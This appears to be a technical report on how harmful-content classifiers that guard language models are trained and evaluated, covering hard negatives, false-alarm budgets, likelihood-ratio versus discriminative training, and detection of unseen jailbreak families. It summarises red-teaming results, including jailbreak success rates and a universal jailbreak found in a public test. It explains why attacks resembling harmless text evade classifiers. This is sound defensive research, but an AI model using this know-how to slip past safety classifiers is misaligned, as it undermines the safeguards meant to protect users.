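# Training harmful-content classifiers on harmless near-misses, and how well they detect new kinds of attack

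## What is a harmful-content classifier, and what is a hard negative?

A harmful-content classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be unsafe and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. Companies that run large language models place these classifiers around the main model because training the model itself to refuse does not stop every jailbreak (a prompt written to make a language model produce content it was trained to refuse). In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against an unguarded version of its Claude model, compared with 4.4% when classifiers were in place.

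Most such classifiers learn from examples labelled by people or other models. Unsafe examples are called positives and harmless ones negatives. Developers often include negatives that closely resemble unsafe text, known as hard negatives or near-misses, to stop the classifier from flagging harmless text. It is less clear whether near-misses also help it catch more attacks, especially attacks unlike any in the training data.

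### From text to decision

The simplest setup uses one classifier to read the user's prompt before the model answers. A second classifier can read the reply, but each then reads only half of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes harmful replies that look harmless unless read alongside the prompt. To catch them, it introduces an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt alone and then keeps scoring the reply, together with the prompt, as the model writes it. Testers who tried to break the older pair of classifiers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries. Against the exchange classifier they found 2 in 226,000, about half the rate, though these counts are small and the two systems guarded different versions of Claude.

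If a model can fetch documents or call tools, a classifier may also check the results. A web page or a tool's output can contain a prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input to make it follow someone other than its user or operator. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, studies a detector that receives one string at a time, keeps no memory of earlier requests, and either blocks the string or passes it on.

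Some classifiers do not read the text directly. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes anyway while it processes the text, so a probe costs very little to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their decision rule has a form that fits most classifiers:

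flag x if σ(f(x) + b) > τ

Here f(x) is the raw number that the probe computes for the text x, b is a constant, and τ is the threshold. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training determines f and b. The developer then chooses τ, normally using data kept apart from the training set. A given value of τ means little by itself. When Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times from different random starting points, the thresholds that did best on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

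A flagged request is not always refused. Kramár and colleagues also test a probe with two thresholds. The probe clears everything below the lower one and flags everything above the upper one, and a slower language model decides the cases in between. Cunningham and colleagues likewise built a first classifier that takes little compute and sends about 10% of traffic to a more accurate second one. This second check lets the first classifier flag far more traffic than a company could refuse.

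### Misses, false alarms and how to count them

A miss is an unsafe example that the classifier does not flag. How much harm it can do depends on the subject, and the systems above are meant to block help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A false alarm is a harmless text that the classifier flags. Shire and Kim note that a user can sometimes get past a model's own mistaken refusal by rephrasing, whereas a block at the gateway is final because the model never receives the request. Kramár and colleagues chose cybersecurity partly because harmful requests there look very much like common and valuable defensive ones, so a classifier that flags too much does the most harm to defenders.

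Three measures recur in this literature.

- Recall is the share of unsafe examples that the classifier flags. It equals one minus the miss rate.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it flags.
- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random unsafe example scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

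Recall and the false-positive rate both depend on the threshold. Lowering it never reduces either, so a recall figure means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing classifiers whose developers set their thresholds differently. Shire and Kim use it this way, but caution that it weights every operating region equally, including those where nobody would run the system.

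Two classifiers with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of attacks at a low false-positive rate. Suppose classifier A scores every attack above 99% of harmless messages but below the other 1%, while classifier B scores 99% of attacks above every harmless message and the other 1% below all of them. Both have an AUROC of 0.99. If the operator accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%, B catches 99% of attacks and A catches none, because A's threshold must be above every attack's score to flag so few harmless messages.

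### Why the false-alarm budget usually sets the threshold

Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic. Take a million messages of which 100 are attacks, and suppose, generously, that the classifier flags all 100.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 17% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 50% |

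Even a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms alongside 100 real attacks. Better recall cannot improve this ratio, because the classifier in the table already catches every attack.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows that when break-ins to computer systems are rare, even accurate detection software can raise mostly false alarms. Axelsson starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. He then imagines a small installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if the software flags all 20, its false-positive rate has to fall to about one in 100,000 before two-thirds of the alarms are genuine. At that rate, cutting recall from 100% to 70% only lowers the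 share of genuine alarms from 66% to 58%. Axelsson had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but he drew on studies of operators in power stations and other plants, and concluded that people whose alarms are wrong half the time will mostly have stopped believing them.

Developers of language-model classifiers therefore tend to decide first how many false alarms they can tolerate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper behind Anthropic's announcement, describes a search for the combination of thresholds that catches the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed caps. One cap limited the increase in false positives to half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set their exchange classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Their final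 system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier one. Some of the flagged messages may be real attacks, so these figures are not quite false-positive rates. Kramár and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of errors in which false alarms on ordinary traffic carry the most weight, which has a similar effect to a cap.

### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a harmless example that is difficult to classify because it shares its words, subject or form with unsafe text. For example, a question about how to store bleach safely is a hard negative because it resembles a request to make a toxic gas. Anthropic's example is a recipe for mustard, which resembles a recipe for mustard gas. In computer security, a hard negative might be an administrator's question about how to protect a server against an attack, which resembles a request to carry out that attack. Hard negatives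 make up a small share of harmless text. An overall false-positive rate is an average over all harmless text, most of which is easy to tell from unsafe text, such as a request for a birthday poem.

In the mustard pair, adding a single word turns the harmless request into the unsafe one. A matched negative is a hard negative built from a particular attack by removing or replacing only the part that makes it an attack. Most hard negatives share a topic or tone with attacks in general but are not paired with a particular one.

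Kramár and colleagues measure false positives separately on hard negatives and on ordinary text unrelated to cybersecurity, because a classifier can do well on ordinary text and badly on hard negatives. The false-positive rate on hard negatives does not predict the rate in use, because real traffic contains far fewer of them. Shire and Kim make the same point about their own test set, which contains 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, prompt injection or the behaviour of models without trying to manipulate anything. They wrote 600 of these prompts to fixed guidelines and took the rest from outside sources.

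Labelling such examples takes judgement because they are designed to be close to the line between harmless and harmful. In *PIDS-Bench*, the first author rechecked 200 of the prompts and found that 3 were not clearly harmless. A second annotator, who could not see the first set of labels, agreed on 199 of the 200. That is good agreement, though a lower rate would not be surprising, because harm depends on who is asking and why.

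The idea of a hard negative comes from image recognition. An object detector checks every position and scale in a picture, so one picture can supply about 100,000 negative examples, nearly all of them uninformative patches of wall or sky. The remedy is to train a first model on a small set of negatives, run it, add the background patches it wrongly takes for the object to the training set, and train again. *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) credits Sung and Poggio with introducing this method, and Dalal and Triggs later used it in an influential detector. In *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues gave an exact version of the procedure for a support vector machine, a classifier that tries to separate the two classes by a margin. They count an example as hard if the current model gets it wrong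 or places it inside the margin. They prove that repeatedly adding hard examples and dropping easy ones ends after finitely many rounds with the same model that training on the full set would have produced.

The idea of a hard negative changes in two ways when applied to harmful text. For Felzenszwalb and colleagues, an example is hard relative to a particular model, and it can stop being hard after the next round of training. People who build text datasets often choose examples that resemble harmful text, as Shire and Kim did with their 600 prompts, but a prompt that looks hard to a person may be easy for the classifier, and vice versa. The examples also serve a different purpose. In the support vector machine proof, mining saves computation, because the full training set already contains the hard patches and the easy ones would not change the result. Writing new near-misses for a text classifier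 may add information that the original data lacked, so the proof doesn't guarantee what the classifier will learn from them.

### Four meanings of "unseen"

Claims that a classifier can handle unseen attacks are hard to compare, because the word covers at least four situations.

The harmful topic may be new, such as when a classifier trained on requests about chemical weapons is given requests about cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues' main experiments cover only cybersecurity, so they do not test this.

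An attack family is a group of attacks that share a method of disguise or persuasion. An attack may come from a new family even though its topic is familiar, and this is what "unseen attack" means below. Kramár and colleagues come close to testing this case when they keep a set of existing jailbreaks out of training and use it only at the end.

The application or the source of the text may also change while the attacks stay much the same. A classifier trained on short prompts may be given very long ones, or one trained on general chat may be used on legal documents or code. This shift affects harmless text too, so it can increase false alarms as well as missed attacks.

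Finally, the attacker may adapt, trying one version after another and keeping what gets through. Shire and Kim explicitly exclude this case by assuming an attacker who draws from a fixed distribution and gets no feedback. Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 was closer to this case. In more than 300,000 chat interactions, 339 people tested a system whose classifiers did not change, and an automated grader told them whether an answer counted. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four people did over the next two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on all eight questions. Recall is an awkward measure when attackers adapt, because there is no fixed set of attacks to calculate it on. Cunningham and colleagues instead report weaknesses found per thousand queries and hours of effort.

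Success in one of these situations is weak evidence of success in the others. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that handle long inputs much better, but they report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Some test sets mix the situations. The held-out jailbreaks in *Constitutional Classifiers* include both entirely new jailbreaks and attempts designed specifically to get around classifiers, so a single recall figure for the whole set does not show how well a classifier detects each kind.

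### Two uses of "negative"

Research on outliers can reverse the meanings of "positive" and "negative". Axelsson distinguishes signature detection, which starts from a description of known bad behaviour, from anomaly detection, which starts from a model of normal behaviour and treats anything unusual as suspect. An anomaly detector for text is built around the harmless class, so if known attacks or other outliers are added to show it what lies outside that class, they serve as negatives. From here on, this report uses the terms as they apply to a harmful-content classifier, where attacks are positives and harmless texts are negatives.

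The phrase "absent from the negative set" can therefore describe opposite gaps. For a harmful-content classifier, it means that training lacked some kind of harmless near-miss, perhaps every question about storing bleach, and the immediate danger is that the classifier will flag such questions. For an anomaly detector, it can mean that training lacked some kind of attack, and the danger is that the detector will miss such attacks. An experiment in which an anomaly detector recognises outliers absent from its negatives is evidence about unseen attacks, but not direct evidence about the effect of leaving out harmless near-misses.

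## What do generative, likelihood-ratio and discriminative training each estimate?

The training method determines what a classifier's score estimates, and therefore which texts rank highest.

Generative fitting trains a model on examples of one class until it gives them high probability. For text, the model is normally a language model, which gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. A developer can fit a language model to unsafe text and flag any text x with a high p(x|unsafe), its probability under that model. The developer can also fit one to harmless text and flag any x with a low p(x|harmless), which is a form of anomaly detection.

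The likelihood-ratio method fits both models and divides one probability by the other:

r(x) = p(x|unsafe) / p(x|harmless)

A text with r(x) = 200 is 200 times as probable under the unsafe model as under the harmless one.

Discriminative training needs neither model. It trains a classifier on labelled examples of both classes to estimate p(unsafe|x), the probability that a text x is unsafe given its content. This differs from p(x|unsafe), which measures how common the text is among unsafe texts. A phrase such as "how do I" may be very common in unsafe text and still be almost no help in telling whether a text is unsafe, because it is just as common in harmless text.

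### Why the ratio is the best score when both distributions are known

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the likelihood ratio is the most powerful test statistic for choosing between two hypotheses (Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe, 2016, *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers*). For a harmful-content classifier, this means that if the developer knows both distributions, flagging the texts with the largest r(x) gives the highest possible recall at any given false-positive rate.

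The reason is that flagging a text x adds p(x|harmless) to the false-positive rate and p(x|unsafe) to recall. The ratio p(x|unsafe)/p(x|harmless) is therefore the recall gained per unit of false-positive rate. For a given limit on the false-positive rate, recall is highest when texts are flagged in descending order of this ratio until the limit is reached.

The proof is short. Let R be the set of texts with r(x) > t, and let S be any other set with a false-positive rate no higher than R's. Texts in both sets contribute equally to both recalls, so only the texts in one set and not the other matter. Each text in R alone has p(x|unsafe) > t · p(x|harmless). Each text in S alone has p(x|unsafe) ≤ t · p(x|harmless). Adding these up gives

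recall(R) − recall(S) ≥ t · [FPR(R) − FPR(S)] ≥ 0

where FPR is the false-positive rate. No rival set can therefore have higher recall than R.

An invented example shows how much the choice of score can matter. Suppose there are only four types of text, and the classifier can distinguish between types but not between texts of the same type.

| Type of text | Share of unsafe text | Share of harmless text | Ratio |
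|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt requests | 40% | 0.2% | 200 |
| Technical questions | 20% | 4.75% | 4.2 |
| Everyday questions | 35% | 95% | 0.37 |
| Oddly formatted text | 5% | 0.05% | 100 |

The operator accepts a false-positive rate of 5%. The classifier ranks text by likelihood ratio and flags blunt requests, oddly formatted text and technical questions. Together these make up exactly 5% of harmless text and 65% of unsafe text, so its recall is 65%.

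A classifier that ranks by p(x|unsafe) also flags blunt requests first, which gives it a recall of 40%. Everyday questions rank next because they are the second most common type of unsafe text. They also make up 95% of harmless text, so flagging them all would exceed the false-positive limit. Flagging a random twentieth of them would reach the limit and raise recall only to about 42%. Flagging technical questions instead would stay within the limit, but they rank lower. The AUROC is 0.81 when ranking by the likelihood ratio and 0.59 when ranking by p(x|unsafe).

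Ranking by low p(x|harmless) does as well as the ratio here, because it flags the same three types, but it does worse with a budget of 0.2%. With that budget, the ratio flags only blunt requests and catches 40% of unsafe text. The harmless model flags oddly formatted text first because it is rarer, so it reaches only three-quarters of the blunt requests and catches 35% of unsafe text. The gap would be larger if harmless traffic also contained many rare texts that attackers never write, such as messages in uncommon languages, because a model of harmless text alone would flag those first.

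The lemma guarantees the best result only for the stated mix of attacks. If every attacker switched to everyday questions, the rule that caught 65% would catch none. No other rule could do much better in this example, because the classifier can't distinguish harmless everyday questions from unsafe ones. Using the whole budget to flag a random selection of everyday questions would catch about 5% of the attacks.

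### How a classifier recovers the ratio

A developer rarely knows either distribution, but a classifier can learn to rank texts by their ratio without a model of either one. Let s(x) be the classifier's output, between 0 and 1, and let π be the share of training examples that are unsafe. The usual training objective is cross-entropy. It charges −log s(x) for each unsafe example and −log(1 − s(x)) for each harmless one, so a confident wrong answer costs a great deal. The average loss is

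L = −π Σ p(x|unsafe) log s(x) − (1 − π) Σ p(x|harmless) log(1 − s(x))

where both sums run over all possible texts.

1. Suppose the model is flexible enough to choose s(x) separately for each text. It can then minimise the loss one text at a time. Write a = π · p(x|unsafe) and b = (1 − π) · p(x|harmless). The text x contributes −a log s − b log(1 − s).
2. The derivative of this with respect to s is −a/s + b/(1 − s). It equals zero when s = a/(a + b). The second derivative is positive, so this is a minimum.
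3. By Bayes' rule, a/(a + b) is p(unsafe|x) for the mix of classes in the training data. The best possible classifier therefore outputs that probability.
4. Dividing the top and bottom by π · p(x|harmless) gives s(x) = r(x)/(r(x) + λ), where λ = (1 − π)/π.
5. This expression rises whenever r(x) rises, so the classifier ranks texts exactly as the ratio does. Rearranging it gives r(x) = λ · s(x)/(1 − s(x)).

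Cranmer and colleagues prove the corresponding result for squared error and note that it also holds for cross-entropy and several other losses. The result fails for a classifier that gives only yes-or-no answers and minimises the number of mistakes, because those answers cannot rank the texts within each group. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a particle physics paper, gives a similar derivation for cross-entropy and calls the method the "likelihood ratio trick". *Training Neural Networks for Likelihood/Density Ratio Estimation* (2019) obtains the same r/(r + 1) form for equal classes. According to *Learning Likelihood Ratios with Neural Network Classifiers* (2023), the best output under some less common losses is the ratio itself, so no rearranging is needed.

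The share of unsafe examples in training changes the scores but not their order. With equal numbers of unsafe and harmless examples, the ideal classifier in the four-type example gives blunt requests 0.995, oddly formatted text 0.990, technical questions 0.81 and everyday questions 0.27. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, the correct probability that a blunt request is an attack is only about 2%, but blunt requests still rank first. A developer can therefore train on a balanced set and choose the threshold afterwards on realistic traffic.

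The result also explains what f(x) + b means in a classifier of the form σ(f(x) + b), such as the probes for Gemini. If cross-entropy training succeeds, f(x) + b equals log r(x) plus a constant that depends on the proportions of the classes in the training data. An increase of 1 in f(x) + b therefore means that r(x) is e times as large, or about 2.7 times.

Training may also get the order right and the values wrong. Cranmer and colleagues show that this is repairable. If s(x) rises or falls steadily with r(x), then the ratio for a text equals the ratio for its score:

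r(x) = p(s(x)|unsafe) / p(s(x)|harmless)

The developer can estimate the right-hand side by plotting one histogram of scores for unsafe examples and another for harmless ones, which is far easier than modelling whole texts. This step is useful for reading the score as a probability or combining it with other evidence, but a classifier that only flags texts above a threshold doesn't need it.

### What each method compares unsafe text with

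*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) compares methods for detecting images that belong to none of the classes a model has learned to recognise. It calls two scores equivalent if they have the same AUROC for every pair of distributions, and proves that this happens exactly when one score is a strictly increasing function of the other. Applying a strictly increasing function to a score leaves its AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on order. The proof of the converse uses two distributions that each consist of a single image. The AUROC is then 1, ½ or 0 depending on how the two images' scores compare, so scores that always have the same AUROC must put every pair of images in the same order. Equivalent scores also have the same false-positive rate at any given recall.

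Their result for ratios follows from step 4 above. The function r/(r + λ) is strictly increasing in r for any positive λ, so the ratio of two perfectly fitted models ranks inputs exactly as a perfect discriminator (a classifier trained to tell the two training sets apart) would. The proportions in which the developer mixes the two sets don't affect this ranking.

They also show that a model of a single class ranks images in the same order as a discriminator between that class and uniform noise. The discriminator ranks images by their likelihood under the class divided by their likelihood under the noise. Every image is equally likely under uniform noise, so the division doesn't change the order.

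For text of a fixed length, uniform noise is a string of words drawn uniformly at random, so ranking by p(x|unsafe) amounts to using a classifier trained to tell unsafe text from such strings. That classifier can rely on grammar and common vocabulary, which harmless text also has. In the four-type example, noise would give each type a probability of 25%. Dividing the unsafe shares by 25% keeps their order, so everyday questions are still wrongly ranked second, because nothing in the training data showed that they are also common in harmless text.

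Ranking by low p(x|harmless) has the opposite problem, because it amounts to telling harmless text from random strings and treating whatever looks most like a random string as suspicious. It can therefore rank a badly typed request for a recipe as much more suspicious than an attack in plain, fluent English.

In theory, the methods differ mainly in the text they compare with the class of interest. Bitterwolf and colleagues reach this conclusion for image detectors. Models of a single class compare that class with uniform noise, one published ratio method uses slightly corrupted copies of the training images, and outlier exposure (training a detector on a sample of out-of-class examples) uses a broad collection of natural images.

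### Why the methods differ with limited data

The derivation made two assumptions that no real training run meets. It averaged over every possible text, but a training set contains only a sample. It also assumed that each text's score could be set separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all texts, so changing one score changes others. Bitterwolf and colleagues stress that their equivalences hold only in the limit of unlimited data. Learning may approach that limit extremely slowly, and each method has its own built-in tendencies.

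They tested how much supposedly equivalent methods differ in practice. They compared two generative models of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with a discriminator trained to tell the same photographs from uniform noise. All three had an AUROC of 1.00 on noise. On photographs of house numbers, which none had seen, the discriminator scored 0.71 and the generative models 0.07 and 0.21. An AUROC of 0.07 means that model usually gave a house number a higher probability than a photograph from the collection it had been fitted to. On pictures of classrooms, the generative models did better, scoring 0.89 and 0.83 against the discriminator's 0.35.

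The likelihood ratio also gave different results from its discriminator, although both used CIFAR-10 and a copy of it with 10% of the pixels in each image altered. On house numbers, the ratio of two fitted models scored 0.13 and the discriminator 0.55. On classrooms, they scored 0.89 and 0.66. The ratio method's developers had reported 0.93 on house numbers, but Bitterwolf and colleagues could not reproduce this with the same code and settings. They attributed the disagreements for the discriminator trained against noise to chance. Random noise almost never resembles a photograph, so the training data left the scores of other photographs largely undetermined.

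The amount of data can also decide which method makes fewer errors. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compare naive Bayes and logistic regression, two simple classifiers that both add up evidence from n features. A feature might be whether a particular word appears in the text. Naive Bayes counts how often each feature occurs in each class, assumes that features are independent within a class, and adds the logarithms of the ratios:

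score = Σ log [p(xᵢ|unsafe) / p(xᵢ|harmless)] + log [p(unsafe) / p(harmless)]

Ng and Jordan call this a generative classifier, but in this report's terms it is a likelihood-ratio method because it fits a model to each class and compares the two. Logistic regression also computes a weighted sum of the features, but it chooses the weights directly to predict the label.

With unlimited data, logistic regression never has a higher error rate than naive Bayes. Both produce a linear rule from the same set, but logistic regression gives the best one, while naive Bayes gives the one implied by its assumption that words are independent. Words in real text are far from independent, so that rule may not be the best.

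With limited data, naive Bayes can do better than logistic regression because it approaches its final error rate with fewer examples. If n is the number of features, naive Bayes can get close with a number of examples proportional to log n, whereas logistic regression may need a number proportional to n. Going from a thousand features to a million would then double the data that naive Bayes needs and multiply the data that logistic regression needs by a thousand.

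Naive Bayes has this advantage because it estimates each feature's frequency separately, by counting. The chance of a large error in any one estimate shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, so about log n examples are enough to estimate all n features' frequencies accurately. The result also requires most texts to score far from the decision boundary, so that small errors in the estimates seldom change the classification. This can happen when a fixed fraction of the features carry information about the label, because the evidence then adds up as n grows.

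The prediction mostly held on the 15 small datasets Ng and Jordan tested. Naive Bayes usually did better with little training data, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the data grew. On a few datasets, mainly ones that may have been too small, logistic regression never caught up. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) concludes that naive Bayes should do better only when samples are small.

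The original proof assumed that logistic regression directly minimises the number of mistakes, which is impractical. In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) removed that assumption and found the same log n and n rates for more than two classes. They also trained both classifiers on features from pre-trained image models, much as a probe is trained. Naive Bayes approached its final error faster in every setting they tried. The crossover, with naive Bayes ahead at first and logistic regression ahead later, appeared for image models pre-trained with labels.

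These results don't show that two large language models, one fitted to each class, would share this advantage. Naive Bayes learns quickly because it is simple enough to fit by counting. A language model has to capture grammar, style and subject matter, most of which have nothing to do with harm. Cranmer and colleagues point out that modelling two complicated distributions is harder than modelling only their ratio.

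Small errors in the fitted models can also cause large errors in the ratio. Suppose a text of a few hundred words has a log-probability of about −600 under both models. If one model's log-probability is off by 1%, the log-ratio is off by 6, and the ratio by a factor of about 400. Only errors that both models share cancel out, which is a reason to start both from the same pre-trained model.

*Discriminative versus Generative Approaches to Simulation-based Inference* (Sluijter, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2025) directly compares the two approaches, using flexible models and plenty of data. The paper fits neural networks to the densities of two classes, trains classifiers to estimate the density ratios, and uses both methods to infer unknown quantities from physics-style data. In a test on simulated data with heavily overlapping classes, each method's uncertainty ranges should have contained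 the true value about 68% of the time. For one of the two quantities, the density method's ranges were too narrow and contained it only about 45% of the time, while the classifiers came closer to 68%. On simulated Higgs boson data, the classifiers gave narrower ranges on average, with similar reliability.

Sluijter and colleagues warn that their results were sensitive to the data and training set-up. Their task was also far from text classification, since each example had only two features and the aim was to describe a whole dataset. Their finding is still compatible with Ng and Jordan's, because they had to fit flexible density models and trained on a million examples or more, whereas the advantage of naive Bayes appears with a simple model and little data. Only tests on real text can show which case a particular harmful-content dataset resembles.

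### Where neither training set has examples

The derivation gives no best score for a text x that has zero probability under both distributions. In that case a and b are both zero, so a/(a + b) becomes 0/0, and the text contributes nothing to the loss whatever score the classifier gives it. Bitterwolf and colleagues also note that the probability a discriminator estimates is defined only where at least one of the two distributions is positive.

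The classifier still gives such texts a score, which comes from its architecture and features. For example, a logistic regression might use individual words as features and start with every weight at zero. Training changes a word's weight only when the word appears in a training example, so every text made entirely of new words gets the same score, σ(b), where b is the constant term, no matter how dangerous the text is.

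A classifier built on a pre-trained language model tends to treat a new word like a familiar one if the language model represents them similarly. This helps if the similarity is related to harm, but it can cause errors if the words are similar only in style. The training loss doesn't measure which kind of similarity the classifier relies on, so two classifiers that fit the training data equally well can disagree about the same new text.

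Using the ratio of two language models' probabilities makes the problem harder to notice but doesn't solve it. Language models normally give every string a probability above zero, so the ratio has a value even for strings far from both training sets, where both probabilities are guesses.

A perfect model of a single class would at least treat all new text the same way. An anomaly detector would flag any text that never occurs in harmless traffic, because p(x|harmless) = 0. A detector built on unsafe text would let through any text that never occurs among known attacks, because p(x|unsafe) = 0. The anomaly detector would catch new kinds of attack, but it would also flag every new kind of harmless text. Fitted models, however, do not reliably flag new inputs, as with the house numbers that received high probabilities.

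Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest choosing a comparison set that covers every possible input, so that the ratio is defined everywhere. Uniform noise does this in theory, but its samples almost never fall near realistic images, so training doesn't determine the scores there. Random strings of words would have the same problem with realistic text.

For an attack family missing from training, it helps to write unsafe text as a mixture. Cranmer and colleagues break ratios down in a similar way for physics data. If family k makes up a share wₖ of attacks and produces text x with probability pₖ(x), then

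r(x) = Σ wₖ · pₖ(x) / p(x|harmless)

A classifier trained without examples of one attack family estimates this sum without that family's term. If an attack from the missing family resembles known attacks, the remaining terms may be large enough to flag it. If the attack resembles nothing in either training set, its score depends on the architecture and features. If it resembles common harmless text, the training data provides good evidence that such text is harmless, so the classifier will let the attack through with high confidence. More data from the same sources would increase that confidence.

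## Which kind of training detects unsafe text better in experiments?

Most harmful-content classifiers in use today are discriminative. Experiments that compare discriminative training with the alternatives mostly use film reviews, news articles or requests to voice assistants, and only a few include toxic or hateful text. The results depend heavily on how much training data there is and how closely the test data resembles it.

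### Guards that write the word "unsafe"

Many current classifiers are language models that read a prompt and write a verdict such as "unsafe". Developers call them guard models, and well-known examples include Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma. A guard generates its answer as text, so it is easy to mistake it for a generative classifier, but its training is discriminative. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, describe the usual approach, in which the guard learns to produce the correct label y for a given prompt x. Its loss on each example is

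−log p(y|x)

This is the cross-entropy loss from the previous section, with words as the labels. Generative fitting would instead train the model to predict the words of the prompt.

Ferrao and colleagues train guards to state the user's intent before giving the label, which works better than giving the label alone. The loss becomes −log p(intent, y|x), which is still conditioned on the prompt, so the training remains discriminative. Training guards to write out their reasoning before the label is discriminative for the same reason.

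Discriminative training is limited by the accuracy of its labels. Ferrao and colleagues asked people to relabel 1,275 difficult prompts, chosen because an earlier classifier had given them a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. The new labels matched the original ones for only 72% of the prompts. A likelihood ratio would not avoid this problem, because the same labels determine which text each of its models is trained on.

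*Prefix Probing* (2025) describes a score that compares the probabilities a language model assigns to typical refusals and typical agreements as openings to its reply. The score resembles a likelihood ratio but isn't one, because it compares probabilities of a reply given the prompt, whereas r(x) compares two probabilities of the prompt itself.

### Classifying by Bayes' rule

A language model can also classify text by comparing how well it predicts the text under each label. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, put a marker for the correct class at the start of each training text and train the model to predict every word that follows. To classify a new text, they run the model once with each marker and add up the log-probabilities of the words. Bayes' rule then gives

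log [p(unsafe|x) / p(harmless|x)] = log r(x) + log [p(unsafe) / p(harmless)]

The paper calls this a generative classifier, but this report calls it a likelihood-ratio method. The same model supplies both probabilities, so errors that don't depend on the marker cancel out in the ratio.

Li and colleagues use only one text dataset, CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Mentions of demographic groups correlate with the labels, so a classifier can use them as a shortcut. Li and colleagues therefore report both average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever subset of comments the classifier handles worst, such as toxic comments about a particular group.

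| Training on CivilComments | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard discriminative | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Discriminative, with balanced classes | 90.1% | 58.1% |
| Discriminative, same architecture as the ratio method | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Same architecture, also trained to predict the text | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The ratio method had the best worst-group accuracy, but its average accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower. With the same architecture, it improved worst-group accuracy by about 26 points. Training the discriminative model to predict the text as well as the label made almost no difference, so the benefit didn't come simply from learning more about language. On the four image datasets, the ratio method also did best under changed conditions, and its ordinary accuracy was higher on three of them.

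Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fact that a model that must predict every word always has more to learn, even from examples that a shortcut would label correctly. When a shortcut fits most of the training data, a discriminative classifier can use it to label most examples correctly and confidently. Those examples then have almost no loss, so the classifier learns little more from them. On CivilComments, the training signal from the majority of examples quickly vanished for the discriminative model but not for the ratio method.

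The researchers also compared simple versions of the two methods on artificial data with one reliable feature, 1,024 noise features and a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time. Linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class and takes the ratio of the two, put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on it until it had thousands. When they made the reliable feature four times as variable, logistic regression did better on both ordinary and shifted data. Attackers disguise the features that would otherwise identify a harmful request, so a dataset of attacks may be closer to the case with the more variable feature.

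The 26-point gap on CivilComments is weaker evidence about harmful-content detection than it appears. If the worst group consists of toxic comments that a discriminative classifier misses, lowering the classifier's threshold can also improve accuracy on that group while reducing average accuracy. Balancing the classes closed more than half the gap between standard training and the ratio method, and lowered average accuracy by only half a point. Comparing recall at the same false-positive rate would distinguish better ranking from a different threshold, but the published figures are accuracies. The experiment also trained every text model from scratch, whereas guards normally start from a pre-trained language model.

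### How data and model size change the result

Kasa, Gupta and colleagues ran a broader comparison in *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025), with 2,835 training runs on nine text datasets. One dataset contains about 25,000 tweets sorted into hate speech, offensive language that isn't hate speech, and neutral text. The offensive tweets are hard negatives for a hate-speech classifier because they use many of the same words as hate speech. The other datasets cover sentiment, emotion and news topics, so the overall results are limited evidence about safety in particular.

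The researchers varied the number of training examples from 128 to the full dataset and tried models with 1, 6 and 12 layers. With one layer, only the discriminative model improved much as the data grew. With 12 layers, the ratio method did better than the discriminative one when there was little data, but its advantage shrank as the data grew, and the discriminative model did better when both used all the data. This resembles the crossover that Ng and Jordan found between naive Bayes and logistic regression, although it appeared only when the models were large enough.

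The best 12-layer model on full datasets was a masked language model, which learns by predicting hidden words in a text. The researchers added the label to each text as an extra word that the model might have to predict. At test time the model estimates p(y|x), as a guard does, but in training it also learns to predict words in the text. This helped on test data that resembled the training data, whereas the extra text prediction in Li and colleagues' experiment didn't help the worst group. A guard built on a pre-trained language model probably already has most of this benefit.

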